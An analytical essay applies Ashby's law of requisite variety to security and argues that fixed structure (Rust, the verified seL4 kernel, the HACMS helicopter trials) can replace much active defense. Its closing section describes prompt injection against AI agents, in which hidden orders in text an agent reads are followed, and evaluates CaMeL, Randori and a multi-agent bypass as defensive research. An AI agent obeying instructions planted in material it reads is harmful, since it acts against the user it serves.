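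Ashby's homeostat found answers that its designer had not worked out. It had four connected units, each with a needle, and moving one needle disturbed the others. If the needles did not settle at their central positions, the machine kept changing its internal settings at random until all four were stable. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, but he had not foreseen in detail which would work for any particular disturbance, and a bystander could rearrange the connections without telling him.

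Ashby used this machine to answer the objection that a device can select only what its maker has told it to select. The maker selects the test and the machine then selects the setting, and the second selection can be much larger than the first. In Ashby's example, a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He picks Green, which is a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

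Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* applies the idea to chess. If a programmer writes down all the good moves, the program can play no better than the programmer. If the program generates alternatives, remembers which succeeded and which failed, and makes better and faster decisions than its programmer could, it will eventually play better. Such a program is still narrow, and Premise 3 leaves out this possibility if it assumes that a narrow system can hold only the responses somebody put there.

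Ashby called the same process, applied to regulators, amplifying regulation. Correcting the temperature of a water-bath a hundred times a day for a year takes 36,500 choices between heating and cooling, or 36,500 bits. Someone who can build a thermostat with 1,000 bits of design decisions gets about 36 times as much selection as he put in. Similarly, twenty men may be unable to control the air in 2,000 rooms by hand but able to maintain 2,000 air-conditioners. The law still holds because the extra selection comes from elsewhere, including the room, whose temperature the air-conditioner measures without a mechanic's help. In the same way, a few people, or one general AI in a laboratory, could produce narrow defenses with far more variety than their makers could exercise directly.

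Search within a domain is enough only if an acceptable result can be identified without help, as it can from the position of the needles in the homeostat, and if failed trials are tolerable. The homeostat's needles can swing about without harm, but a hospital can't try random settings on a ventilator while a patient is using it. Ashby's answer was to search in a model, as the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier did when they calculated Neptune's position instead of sweeping the sky with a telescope. Defenders can do this much more easily for a computer network, which they can copy, than for a city or an epidemic.

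The search also has to finish in time. Apart from testing components separately, Ashby relied on two kinds of shortcut. One is prior knowledge. In his example, a searcher looks for one of 40 black squares among 144. This takes about 3.6 trials on average if the black squares lie at random, but no more than about 2.4 if the searcher knows that they are grouped in certain quarters of the board. The other is continuity, where a small change in the answer makes a small change in the result. Much of aircraft design has this property, so a designer can improve a wing step by step. In chess, however, moving a rook by one square can turn a good position into a lost one. Security is often closer to chess. A password with one wrong letter is as useless as any other wrong password, and a nearly correct repair to a program may leave it as easy to break into as before.

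Some of the defender's problems meet these conditions better than others. Finding flaws in software meets them well, since a test program can crash a copy millions of times without hurting anybody. Judging whether a news video is misleading meets them badly, because no automatic test can settle it. An attack in a domain nobody has thought about fails the first condition, since nobody has built a test for it. The defender may notice that the essential variables are out of range, for instance that the telephones have stopped working, and then regulate by error. But if the telephones depend on a thousand systems, a random search through changes to all of them could take far too long, and knowing how telephones work would help more than speed.

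### Finding flaws in software

Programmers have long used narrow search to find flaws. A fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of partly random inputs and records which ones make it crash. Like the homeostat, it combines random variation with a fixed test, but it searches for failure rather than stability.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the American defense research agency DARPA, tested what such tools can do with AI added. In the finals, held in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help on widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Each system had to find a flaw, show that it was real, usually by producing an input that triggered it, and repair it without breaking the program. According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that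 the organisers had not planted.

Nouri, writing a few days before the results, cited the competition as a demonstration of what purpose-built defensive AI can do. The finalists' systems were purpose-built, since none could have screened a DNA order. But they combined fuzzers and other conventional analysis tools with large language models, including general-purpose ones from commercial AI companies. The models suggested promising inputs, read code and drafted repairs, and the conventional tools tested the results and rejected what failed. The competition therefore only partly supports the idea that narrow AI is enough, because the finished systems and their goal were narrow but some of their most useful parts were general.

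The planted flaws make it possible to count what the systems missed, but the organisers chose them, and they may differ from the flaws attackers would use. The 18 real flaws are better evidence of practical value, but nobody knows how many others the systems missed.

Later reports give general models a larger role. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, some of it in projects that had been through years of automated testing. The model had ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for finding flaws. One flaw was in a library that writes GIF images. The library assumed that a compressed image is always smaller than the original, which is usually true, but someone who understands the compression method can design an image that grows when compressed. A test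 that ran every line of the library could still miss the flaw, because only an image with a particular, unlikely structure triggers it.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic sells these models and chose which examples to publish, so the examples are weak evidence of how often the models fail or raise false alarms. The individual findings are easier to trust because a program's maintainers can check a reported flaw.

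These cases are evidence that fast, narrow search is not always enough, even in software, which suits it well. Understanding what a piece of code is for let a model find inputs that random variation had missed. The cases give weaker support to premise 3, that only general AI will do. A model that knew about programs, file formats and compression but nothing about medicine or law might have found the same flaws, and nobody has shown that it would not. The evidence also comes from a domain where answers can be checked quickly. In biology, where a laboratory test may take weeks, a general model could suggest many more responses than anyone has time to try.

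Finding a flaw also takes different abilities from protecting against it. Once programmers have corrected the GIF library, every computer with the new version handles the awkward image safely, without an AI to recognise the attack.

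## How fixed structure lowers the variety a defender must match

The corrected GIF library counts against premise 4, the claim that only a matching response can absorb the variety of the attacks. An attacker can still design any number of images that grow when compressed, but on a computer with the corrected library they all have the same outcome. The program keeps running without anyone responding.

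Ashby knew of this kind of protection but set it aside. He describes two extreme ways to keep disturbances from the essential variables. One is "a simple passive block", such as the tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. Tree bark, a seal's blubber and the human skull are other examples. The other is to parry, like a fencer in a duel who wears no armour. The fencer has to watch the opponent, prepare for each thrust and meet it with a movement as complex as the thrust. If this works, the fencer's blood volume stays normal, much as if there had been no duel.

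Ashby thought that the tortoise's passive defense and the fencer's active one were fundamentally the same, because both keep variety from reaching what they protect. But he said that his remaining chapters would consider the fencer's kind, and the law of requisite variety comes in the next one. Few real defenders rely on only one kind. The fencer also has a skull, and the tortoise can pull in its head. Ashby counted parts of the surroundings as protection if an organism uses them that way, such as a rabbit's burrow or a hermit crab's shell. Anyone who applies his law to a defender must therefore also count any fixed protection it has.

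### The law with repeated outcomes

The place to add it is the condition that no outcome occurs twice in a column, which Ashby relaxed a few pages after he introduced it. His earlier table with five rows and four columns breaks it in every column (the columns are in a different order here):

| D's move | R plays γ | R plays β | R plays α | R plays δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | b | a |
| 2 | a | d | a | d |
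| 3 | a | a | d | a |
| 4 | a | b | d | b |
| 5 | b | a | d | d |

If R wants *a*, it can play γ against the first four moves and β against the fifth. Two responses are enough for five moves, and R needs to know only whether D has played 5. Without repeated outcomes, R would need at least five responses and would have to tell all five moves apart. Repeated outcomes therefore reduce both the number of moves a defender must tell apart and the number of responses it needs.

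For a general formula, Ashby supposed that each outcome occurs *k* times in its column. R can then hold one outcome over *k* times as many rows as before. In bits, this gives

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R

The last term in the book is "log V_R", but V_R is already a logarithm, so the extra "log" must be a slip. The entropy version that follows confirms this, because its minimum for the outcomes is H(D) − K − H(R), where K is the buffering in Aulin's formula.

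This version limits how few different outcomes R can get. A defender usually wants to know something else, which is the smallest number of responses that could bring every attack to an acceptable end. Suppose there are *r* attacks, *c* responses and *m* acceptable outcomes. Each acceptable outcome occurs at most *k* times in a column, so a column has at most *k* × *m* places where the defender succeeds, and *c* columns have at most *c* × *k* × *m*. Every attack needs at least one such place in its row. Therefore

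c ≥ r/(k·m)

With *k* = 1, this is the earlier count for a tolerant goal. The table shows what happens to 1,024 attacks as *k* rises, if only one outcome is acceptable:

| Attacks that end alike under one response (k) | Fewest responses | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0 |

A defender in the last row can give its one response permanently, as the tortoise does. It does not have to recognise the attack, so premise 2 does not apply to it either, and general AI would not improve its protection against these attacks.

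The extended count also removes the problem in the earlier example of the hospital that can bear short outages. Timing the outages to the second gives a *k* of 1 and an *m* of 1,024, and recording them all as "short outage" swaps the two values. The product is 1,024 either way, so one response may be enough.

Repeated outcomes help the defender only if they are acceptable. Suppose that in the five-row table *a* stands for the theft of a hospital's records and *b* is the only safe outcome. Column γ contains four thefts, and no response to moves 2 and 3 is safe, because those rows have no *b*. A network has many repeats of this kind if any intruder who steals one administrator's password gains control of everything. In the count, *k* must therefore refer only to acceptable outcomes.

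The formula also assumes that outcomes repeat equally often, while a real structure may stop most attacks and do nothing about the rest. Suppose a wall stops 1,000 of 1,024 attacks, and the other 24 have nothing in common. With *k* = 1,000, the formula gives a minimum of two responses, but the defender may need 25: the wall and one response for each remaining attack. The minimum is correct but much too low to be useful. It is better to remove the rows the wall handles and count the others separately. Those 24 attacks amount to about 4.6 bits, down from 10, and an attacker who looks for gaps will use them far more often than their share of the table suggests.

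Adams and colleagues make a similar complaint about computer security. They accept that encrypted web connections and two-factor logins fixed particular weaknesses, but point out that insecure web servers remained. Each fix removed a group of rows and left the others unchanged.

### Three ways to need fewer responses

A defender can improve its position without adding responses by removing possible attacks (a smaller *r*), making more attacks end the same way (a larger *k*) or tolerating more outcomes (a larger *m*). Suppose a town hall receives documents from the public by email, and attackers have 1,024 kinds of malicious file. At first, each kind needs its own response, and the only acceptable outcome is that the office works as usual.

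The town hall first accepts only plain text and photographs, which leaves 128 kinds of attack. Then a program turns every file into a flat picture before any employee opens it. The conversion removes code hidden in a file, so suppose that 32 attacks now have the same outcome under each response. Some attacks may still damage the computer that does the converting, so the town hall uses a spare machine with nothing else on it. It can lose this machine for a day without harm, so that loss becomes a second acceptable outcome.

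| After this change | Attacks (r) | Attacks that end alike (k) | Acceptable outcomes (m) | Fewest responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Only text and photographs | 128 | 1 | 1 | 128 |
| Files become pictures | 128 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| Spare machine converts them | 128 | 32 | 2 | 2 |

The figures are invented, but the savings add up in bits: 3 for the file types, 5 for the conversion and 1 for the spare machine. A defender can compare structure with extra responses on this scale. Here the structure does as much to meet the minimum as increasing the number of responses from 2 to 1,024 would.

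The conversion lowers variety by merging states. Ashby gives the example of a rule that changes A to B, B to C, and leaves C as it is. Applied to a row of As, Bs and Cs, the rule leaves only Bs and Cs, and applied again it leaves only Cs. A rule that sends each state to exactly one state can never increase variety, because it can merge states but can't split one into several. A rule chosen at random loses about a third of a large variety at the first step. Ashby compares this to *n* hunters who each shoot at a randomly chosen deer in a herd of *n* and hit only about two-thirds of the herd, because some pick the same animal. This reduces variety by little more than half a bit, so a useful converter has to merge far more states than chance would.

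Merging also affects honest files. The town hall's converter would remove the formulas from an accountant's spreadsheet too, if the office still accepted spreadsheets. Ashby treats this as a problem of control, in which the owner's choices should affect the outcome and the disturbances should not. In one of his exercises, the owner sends 20 bits a second and the disturbances bring 5, but the outcome varies by only 2 bits a second if the regulator does nothing. The fixed structure absorbs the other 3, so the regulator needs to receive only 2 bits a second about the disturbances, besides the owner's 20. A structure that blocked everything would absorb all 5 bits, but it would also block the owner's choices.

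Fixed structure therefore restricts legitimate users least when their needs are narrow. A water pump needs only a few commands, so its designer can leave out everything else. But an office computer has to open unfamiliar files and run new programs, so any rule strict enough to stop every attack would probably stop some legitimate work too.

Ashby mentions the third way, tolerating more outcomes, when he discusses very large systems. He calls lowering standards "somewhat trivial", though not to be forgotten. For a defender, tolerating more outcomes can take real engineering, as with the spare machine, which turns a serious loss into a minor one. It is trivial, or worse, when the town hall just decides to accept leaks of its residents' records, since more outcomes then count as acceptable but the residents still bear the loss.

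### The designer and the regulator

Ashby's law limits what a regulator can do with a given outcome table, but it doesn't prevent anyone from changing the table. For example, a night guard has to work with a warehouse's existing walls and locks, which an architect chose and the owner can add to.

Ashby acknowledged that the table might block some of the variety without any action by the regulator. He thought this was "occasionally" enough for survival, but that the regulator more commonly had to suppress the rest. This is a judgement about living things, not part of the theorem. People can rebuild computer networks and hospitals to block more variety, whereas a tortoise cannot choose a thicker shell.

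Rohlf (2025), in *The definition of cyber "defense"*, a post on the security blog Root Cause, objects that people who discuss AI governance often use "defender" only for staff who monitor running systems and respond to incidents. He wants the word to include the engineers who design and write software, because their work prevents vulnerabilities. In Ashby's terms, the narrow definition covers the regulator and leaves out the people who choose the table. Starting from that definition means accepting much of premise 4 before the argument begins, since the only defenders left are those whose job is to respond.

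Rohlf still favors using AI for defense. He argues that AI gives software builders significant advantages of scale and automation, and that a policy based on the narrow definition could slow security teams down without preventing offensive uses. He believes AI has more potential to help defense than offense, but his post offers no measurements to support this. It shows more about where defenders could gain an advantage than about how well they will do.

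A supporter of general AI could reply that designing the fixed structure also requires variety. Ashby would partly agree, because he regarded making a machine with the desired properties, instead of some other machine, as an act of regulation. He imagined the designer giving every instruction by telephone. In one of his exercises, a designer must choose three electrical resistances, each with seven possible values. There are 343 possible designs, so the designer has to supply 8.4 bits. A secure operating system involves vastly more choices, and one wrong choice may leave a flaw. Perhaps only general AI could make all of them correctly.

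But a designer has advantages that someone responding to an attack lacks. The designer may have months to choose, test and start again, and the result then protects every copy against every later attack of the kinds it covers. Several people can also share the work. Ashby describes a husband who decides that a new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves his wife to choose among the models that remain. Each makes part of the selection, and the parts add up when measured in bits. In software, the author of a programming language can rule out some flaws, the author of a library can rule out others, and the administrator who installs the program can rule out still more.

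The designer doesn't need to foresee each attack either, as long as every attack depends on a step that the structure prevents. A tortoise's shell protects it from a predator that no tortoise has met before, provided the predator has to bite through the shell. Finding the step that all the attacks share may take a lot of intelligence, which is a reason to give designers capable AI. It is a much weaker reason to put general AI in every hospital, because the hospital can install the finished design.

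### Constraint

Ashby calls such restrictions constraints. A constraint exists when the variety under one condition is smaller than the variety under another. The sexes have a variety of two, but a boys' school has a variety of one. The three lamps of a British traffic light could show eight combinations if each went on and off independently, but they show only four. Four loose chair legs can each move and turn in six independent ways, 24 in all, but once a carpenter joins them into a chair, they can move only together, in six ways.

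Constraints differ greatly in strength. In another of Ashby's examples, soldiers line up in a single rank, which ten soldiers can do in 3,628,800 different orders, or 21.8 bits. A rule that no man may stand next to someone with the same birthday would exclude few of these orders, and usually none. A rule that no man may stand to the left of a taller man is just as easy to state, but it leaves only one order if their heights all differ, which removes all 21.8 bits. For the same reason, the number of locks or security rules in an organisation is a poor measure of its protection.

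A strong constraint can be quick to apply because it excludes whole groups. Ashby imagines a search for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he puts at about 10⁷³ atoms. A machine that checked a million atoms a second would need so many centuries that the number would not fit across his page. Someone who could ask which half contained the atom, then repeat the question for that half, would find it in 243 questions, or just over four minutes at one question a second. A defender who blocks malicious files one at a time is searching like the machine. Each rule that makes half of the remaining attacks impossible removes one bit of variety, however many attacks remain.

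In his chapter on very large systems, Ashby argues that the main difficulty is usually the variety of the disturbances rather than size. An organism that seems too small for its task can survive only if it lowers its standards, increases its capacity, or faces disturbances with less variety than first appeared. First estimates of variety are often too high because they treat the parts of a disturbance as independent when they are not. The argument for general AI goes straight to increasing capacity, which assumes that the first estimate of the attackers' variety is correct.

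Ashby's main example is repetition. If one of three disturbances, such as a draught, sunshine or a cold object, affects a water-bath on each of 400 occasions, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a variety of about 634 bits. But because the same three disturbances recur, a machine with the right response to each can deal with any sequence. Attackers who keep inventing new kinds of attack would remove this repetition, which is why premise 1 matters so much.

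Ashby's definition of constraint leaves out its cause, which matters here. He notes that a statement about whether the parts of a set vary independently refers to what somebody has observed and need not mention any cause. For example, an anti-aircraft gunner can predict where a plane will be because a plane can't jump from one place to another, each type of plane flies in its own way, and pilots have habits. The first constraint is physical, but the last may not hold for the next pilot.

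Similarly, only some constraints on attackers are reliable. Suppose every past intruder into a company used a stolen password. If the system offers no other way in, a cleverer intruder will also need a password. If stealing one was merely the easiest way, an attacker with general AI may find another, and a defense that guards only against stolen passwords will then fail. The record of past attacks looks the same in both cases, so defenders have to know why the attacks were uniform. They can safely rely on that uniformity only if the attacker cannot change its cause. Ashby counted every law of nature as a constraint, and those at least bind every attacker, whatever AI it has.

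Adams and colleagues use "constraint" more narrowly, for the mechanisms regulators use to reduce variety. In this sense a constraint is something that defenders impose, as in their example of a rule for neighbouring digits. Defenders have to discover the constraints that already exist and check that they will last, whereas the constraints they impose are only as good as the means of enforcing them. For example, employees can ignore a rule against opening strange files, so a computer that cannot open such files excludes those attacks more reliably.

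### Attenuation

Stafford Beer made reducing variety part of his theory of management. In his scheme, customers, competitors and employees can together do far more things than any manager can follow. Organisations cope by amplifying the manager's variety, for instance by delegating decisions, and by attenuating, or reducing, the variety that reaches the manager. A price list attenuates variety because customers no longer bargain over each item, and a form with ten boxes to tick does so by limiting the possible answers. Beer held that the varieties of managers, operations and surroundings tend to balance anyway, and that designers should bring this about with as little damage to people, and as little cost, as possible.

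His warning about damage applies to defenders too, because attenuation happens even when an organisation doesn't design it. If a hospital's security staff cannot read all their alarms, they will ignore some, which reduces the variety that reaches them but doesn't change the attacks.

In Ashby's diagram, variety from the disturbance follows a harmful path through the table to the essential variables and a useful path to the regulator, which needs the information it carries. He used this to explain why animals with so much to fear have sensitive skins and are curious enough to take in more variety than they immediately need. They should block the harmful path as completely as they can and make the useful one as large as possible. A filter on the harmful path reduces the number of responses a defender needs. The same filter on the useful path reduces the information about the attack, I(D;R),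 and worsens the defender's results if the responses depend on that information.

An organisation can easily confuse blocking threats with discarding information about them. If the town hall's mail system silently deletes every file it refuses, employees are safe from those files, but nobody learns that an attacker has tried forty kinds of file in a week. Listing the refused files and storing them where they can do no harm would preserve that information. To avoid too many reports, Beer proposed an alarm that goes up to the next level only when a unit's results depart from what it is capable of, and continues upward if nobody deals with the cause in time.

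### How much the structure absorbs

Premise 4 amounts to setting K to zero, and nothing in the law supports this. Determining whether a particular system has enough structure requires examining its outcome table.

The formula suggests how to do this, since K measures what happens when the regulator never changes its response. A company could let testers attack a copy of its network while the security staff do nothing. The structure handles the attacks that still end acceptably. Sorting the rest by the response each one needs would show how many responses the company must have ready. Testers find only the attacks they think of, so the result is a lower limit on the number that get through, and the company would need to repeat the test as attackers' tools improve.

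How much fixed structure helps will differ greatly between domains. If a company lets a telephone caller change a supplier's bank details, its security depends on what an employee believes, and an employee who has to talk to strangers can always be told a convincing lie. Little fixed structure can make every lie lead to the same outcome without also preventing the conversation. The company can still require two employees to change the details, or hold large payments for two days. To get the money, a caller who has deceived one employee must then also deceive the second, or keep the first convinced until the two days are over.

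## Fixed constraints in use: software, AI agents and airborne disease

Fixed constraints can do little against lies told to a clerk who answers the telephone, because the clerk has to listen to strangers. They can do more in software and in the air inside buildings, where researchers have measured how well several of them work. Memory-safe programming languages rule out a common class of software flaw. A mathematical proof shows that the seL4 kernel keeps programs isolated from one another. CaMeL, a design for AI agents, separates the user's instructions from the material the agent reads. Respirators, air filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill airborne microbes. With each of these constraints, one unchanging response produces the same outcome against many different attacks, and *k* in Ashby's formula is the number of those attacks.

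### Memory-safe languages

A running program keeps its data in numbered cells of memory. Most operating systems rely on C and C++, in which the programmer must reserve enough cells and stop using them after giving them back. If a program reserves 100 cells for a name and a file supplies 120 letters, the last 20 overwrite whatever lies next to the name. If the overwritten data controls what the program does next, an attacker who chose the letters may be able to take over the program. The flaw in the GIF library was an overflow of this type. Using cells after giving them back causes similar trouble, because they may hold something else by then.

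Rust, the language Google chose for new code in the lower layers of Android, prevents both errors. If it is not certain in advance that an access falls inside the reserved block, Rust checks the access when it happens and stops the program when the 101st letter arrives. Rust catches the other error before the program runs. Every piece of data has one owner, and the compiler, which turns the programmer's text into machine instructions, rejects any code that could use the data after its owner has released it.

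The program stops no matter what an attacker puts in the oversized file. Someone still has to decide whether stopping belongs in the acceptable set. A program that makes thumbnails can stop and restart without much harm, but one that steers an aircraft cannot.

Google has published figures on Android for several years. Google (2022) reported on the versions up to Android 13, and Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, continued the series:

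| Year | Share of Android vulnerabilities that were memory errors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | below 20% | not stated |

The last row comes from a post of 13 November 2025, so it leaves out the last weeks of that year. The share alone would be weak evidence, because it also falls when other kinds of vulnerability become more common. The number is stronger evidence, because it fell by more than four-fifths in five years while Android kept growing.

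Google achieved this without rewriting Android, most of which was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. This worked because flaws are concentrated in new code. If flaws have an average lifetime of λ years, the share still present after *t* years is e^(−t/λ). Google uses 2.5 years for λ, so five-year-old code keeps e^(−2), or about 13.5%, of its original flaws, which makes its flaw density 7.4 times lower than that of new code. Lifetimes from a study of open-source projects give a smaller factor of 3.4. A company that uses a safe language only for its new code therefore stops adding memory errors, and the old ones decline as people find and fix them.

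The curve describes flaws that people found at past rates. If AI systems search old code more thoroughly, as the discovery of a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg suggests they can, they may find more flaws than expected in code that looked nearly clean. Old code still has serious flaws. Google's security bulletin for November 2026 lists a critical overflow in the part of Android that makes preview images, in a file with a 2017 copyright notice. According to Cybernews' *Google patches massive Android flaw* (2026), 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix.

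Vander Stoep compares the density of memory-safety flaws in Rust itself with that in C and C++. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, and its engineers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is very little to base a rate on. If such flaws occur at random, finding one in 5 million lines is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million, which would still be some 900 times lower than for C and C++. Researchers have also had less time to search the Rust code, but it is young, and flaws are usually most common in young code.

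That one flaw was an overflow in a library for reading images, and it shows how the guarantee can fail. Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe" and do some of the checking themselves, which they sometimes need to do when working directly with hardware or older code. About 4% of Android's Rust is in such blocks. Android's memory allocator, another fixed structure, puts forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, so the overflow ran into one and crashed the program instead of silently corrupting its data. Google repaired the flaw before any public release.

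Memory safety also doesn't address the other 80% or so of Android's vulnerabilities. A memory-safe program can still show one customer another customer's bank statement if its programmer forgot to check who was asking.

The burden of moving to Rust, a stricter language, falls mainly on the programmers who have to learn it. People who use Android phones have no reason to notice the change. Google's figures are favorable even for programmers. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review, and engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google did not assign programmers to languages at random, and keener engineers may have moved to Rust first, but many engineers contribute in both languages.

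### The seL4 kernel and the helicopter trials

A safe language stops an attacker from corrupting a program but doesn't guarantee that the program does what its designers intended. Researchers have proved that the seL4 kernel does. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and decides what memory and devices every other program may use. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves out everything that can run outside it, and has about 10,000 lines of C.

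*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article by members of the seL4 team, describes what they proved about the kernel. The basic result is functional correctness, which means that the C code can do only what its formal specification allows. In seL4 a program can act on an object only if it holds a capability, an entry kept by the kernel that names the object and the permitted actions. Further proofs, about isolation, show that in a suitably configured system no program can gain more authority than the access policy allows (authority confinement), change data that the policy does not let it change (integrity), or learn about another program without permission (confidentiality).

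These theorems let a defender remove rows from the outcome table without listing them. An intruder who has taken over a camera program can run any code inside it, but the kernel blocks every attempt to read or alter a separate flight program.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that the original proof had about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. They put the effort at about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest for tools and methods that later projects could reuse. A computer checks every step of the proof, so people don't have to check it by hand.

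The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the machine and a small amount of code written directly in machine instructions were correct. A later proof covered the compiled program on ARMv7 processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. The confidentiality proof still does not cover timing channels, through which one program learns something from how long another takes. The specification could also be wrong for its purpose, as when a designer mistakenly gives the camera program permission to write to the flight program. A proof does not rule out attacks that violate its assumptions, but proving a result requires stating them.

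DARPA, which also ran the AI Cyber Challenge, tested the approach in a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a team of professional hackers attacked the ordinary version, which Boeing had designed for safety rather than security. They gained enough access that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

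Engineers then rebuilt the software of the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the computer that does the flying. They first ran the old system unchanged on top of seL4, which adds no security by itself. They then split it into parts with only a few narrow connections and rewrote the critical parts, including communications and cryptography, in a safer language. The camera software and the Linux system beneath it did not change. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, describes the result as two partitions, one for everything critical to security and one for the rest.

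In February 2017, according to DARPA, the hackers tried again during a flight with two test pilots on board. They had all the code and documentation, and the defenders had given them full control of the camera partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. A second attack came from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the helicopter. The worst they could do from the camera partition was send false data to the mission software, which checked what it received.

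The trial adds evidence that the proof could not, because hackers can look for assumptions that fail, but it involved only one team and one aircraft. The seL4 project also reports that in 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to take over a small drone protected in the same way, and that none succeeded. This is weaker evidence, since nobody knows how hard the participants tried. The design was not meant to prevent jamming of the radio link.

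Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* puts the cost of the project that produced the aircraft technology at 18 million dollars over four and a half years, shared by five organisations. Most of that was research. The 2018 article argues that such systems can now cost less than traditional testing, though its writers have a stake in the method. The article mentions no loss of capability in the helicopter, which flew its usual missions. The method works when the security property follows from which parts may communicate. It is much less useful when the connections change while the system is running, or when the property depends on many large components behaving correctly. Aircraft software suits the method well because its jobs are fixed.

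### Agents that cannot take orders from what they read

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or make payments. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads for its user, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Filters trained to recognise such instructions have done badly against attackers who adapt to the filters.

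Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed CaMeL, which does not try to recognise injections at all. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of Monday's meeting to Ana, whose address appears in the minutes. CaMeL proceeds as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short computer program. The program finds the minutes, extracts Ana's address and sends the file there.
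2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading untrusted text, as in finding the address, it passes the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each use of a tool, it checks these records against a security policy.

If the minutes contain a hidden order to delete the user's calendar, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the model that could have added one never receives the minutes. The same is true of any hidden order to take an additional action, however the attacker words it. But the program does take Ana's address from the minutes, so the policy has to catch a false one, for instance by blocking the file from going to anyone who cannot already read it.

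Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, counted how many attacks fall on either side of this line in the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and plants injections in what they read. In 97 of the 144 pairs of a task and an attack, the attack needed an action that the program for the task would never include, so separating the plan from the data should be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the legitimate program already contained the steps the attack needed, so the defense depended on the policy. The exception was a task in which the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The model sometimes wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, and with the policies off this let attacks through.

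CaMeL's security results are good, but how many tasks it loses is much less settled:

| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, AgentDojo | 77% | 84% with no defense |
| *SecureClaw*, all 97 AgentDojo tasks | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | 37.5% with policies on | 67% and 71% with policies off |

*SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival defense and ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, so its low figure for CaMeL may partly reflect the adapter. None of the 629 attacks in that test succeeded against CaMeL. Garby and colleagues also propose a rival, but they ran CaMeL with its policies both on and off, which makes the effect of the policies easier to see. Turning the policies on cut completed runs from 32 of 48 to 18 with one model and from 34 to 18 with another. The three tests used different models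 and settings, so how much CaMeL reduces task completion probably depends heavily on the policy and on how well the model can plan.

Some of the losses are a matter of convenience. The privileged model has to write its program before anyone has looked at the data, so it needs an exact description of the format of each tool's results, whereas a person or an ordinary agent could just look at them. Other losses follow from the goal itself. If a user writes "pay the bill described in this file", the payee's details have to come from the file, and no rule based on where a value came from can tell a genuine bill from a forged one.

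Garby and colleagues built a successor called Randori that handles such cases explicitly. Its planning model can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable for a particular use, but only before it sees any untrusted data. Randori also tests its program on an artificial copy of the user's account until the program runs, so that error messages from the real data cannot influence the plan. With its checks always on, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs with each of two models and 31 with a third. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. When the planning model could not mark values as acceptable, Randori blocked that attack too, but it completed only 30 and 26 runs with the two models tested this way.

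The guarantees also differ in strength. CaMeL's interpreter has not been proved secure, and Garby and colleagues found places where it loses track of where a value came from. They wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved that secret data cannot influence public outputs, except that an observer may learn something from whether the program finishes. The proof assumes that the tools' developer labels each source correctly and puts a check on every sensitive action.

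A constraint that holds for one agent may not hold for several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents, one to read a database, one to send messages and one to direct the other two. The directing agent treated the database's contents as data but included them in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but an injection still succeeded. The paper proves that this weakness exists in any such hierarchy of agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data, under a mild assumption about what users may ask for.

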